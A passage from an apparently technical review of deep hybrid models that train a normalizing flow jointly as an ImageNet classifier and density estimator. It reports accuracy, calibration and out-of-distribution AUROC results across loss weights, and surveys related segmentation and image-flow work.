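| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| ∞ (classification only) | 76.3% | 47.01 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

For β = 1, the paper prints a mean AUROC of 0.679, but its 15 separate values average 0.756, as in the table.

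Training worked at every weight, and accuracy changed gradually instead of dropping at a threshold. This shows that a flow can learn to separate 1,000 classes while it also models 150,528 dimensions. A deep hybrid model might not be as stable on ImageNet, because the network tested here is invertible and so can't gain density by shrinking its features.

At a weight of 1/D, the density loss reduced accuracy by 9.0 percentage points, compared with 1.6 on CIFAR-10. Switching to an invertible network reduced accuracy by only 1.1 points. A higher β recovers most of the accuracy but ruins the density model. From β = 4 upwards, the network fits the images worse than a model that treats all 256 values of every pixel as equally likely, which would score 8 bits per dimension.

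The clearest benefit of joint training was that it made the classifier less overconfident. Among predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, ResNet-50 made 6.75 times as many errors as its confidence implied. For the jointly trained model with β = 1, the ratio was 3.87.

The mean AUROCs combine very different results for different corruptions. For the classifier the group considers most robust (β = 2), the AUROC was 0.985 for impulse noise and 0.965 for fog, but 0.309 for snow and 0.441 for changes in brightness. The model therefore tended to rate snowy photographs as more typical than clean ones. All the test images showed familiar classes, so the experiment didn't test whether the network would detect an unfamiliar animal.

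### Street scenes and larger image flows

Joint training has also worked for semantic segmentation of two-megapixel street scenes, in Grcić and colleagues' NFlowJS. But the flow in NFlowJS only generates outlier patches and does not have to estimate the density of a whole scene.

*Hybrid Open-set Segmentation* (2023) comes closer to a deep hybrid model. It extends an ordinary segmentation network to also output, for each pixel, an unnormalized likelihood and the probability that the pixel comes from the training distribution. The anomaly score combines these two outputs, and the paper reports good detection with negligible extra computation.

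"Unnormalized" means that the likelihoods need not add up to one over all possible inputs. The network can therefore compute its score without a flow or a log-determinant, so shrinking the features brings no automatic gain. But the network could also assign a high likelihood everywhere, so it has to learn from negative examples, which can come from another dataset, a generative model trained at the same time, or both. A normalizing flow doesn't need negative examples because raising the density in one region necessarily lowers it elsewhere.

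Image flows have also grown. TarFlow, a 2024 flow built from transformer layers, models the pixels of ImageNet photographs directly. It shows that flows can handle more varied images than those in CIFAR-10, but it is an image generator, not a joint classifier and OOD detector. Li and colleagues' results with RealNVP also suggest that modeling pixel density better would not necessarily improve detection.
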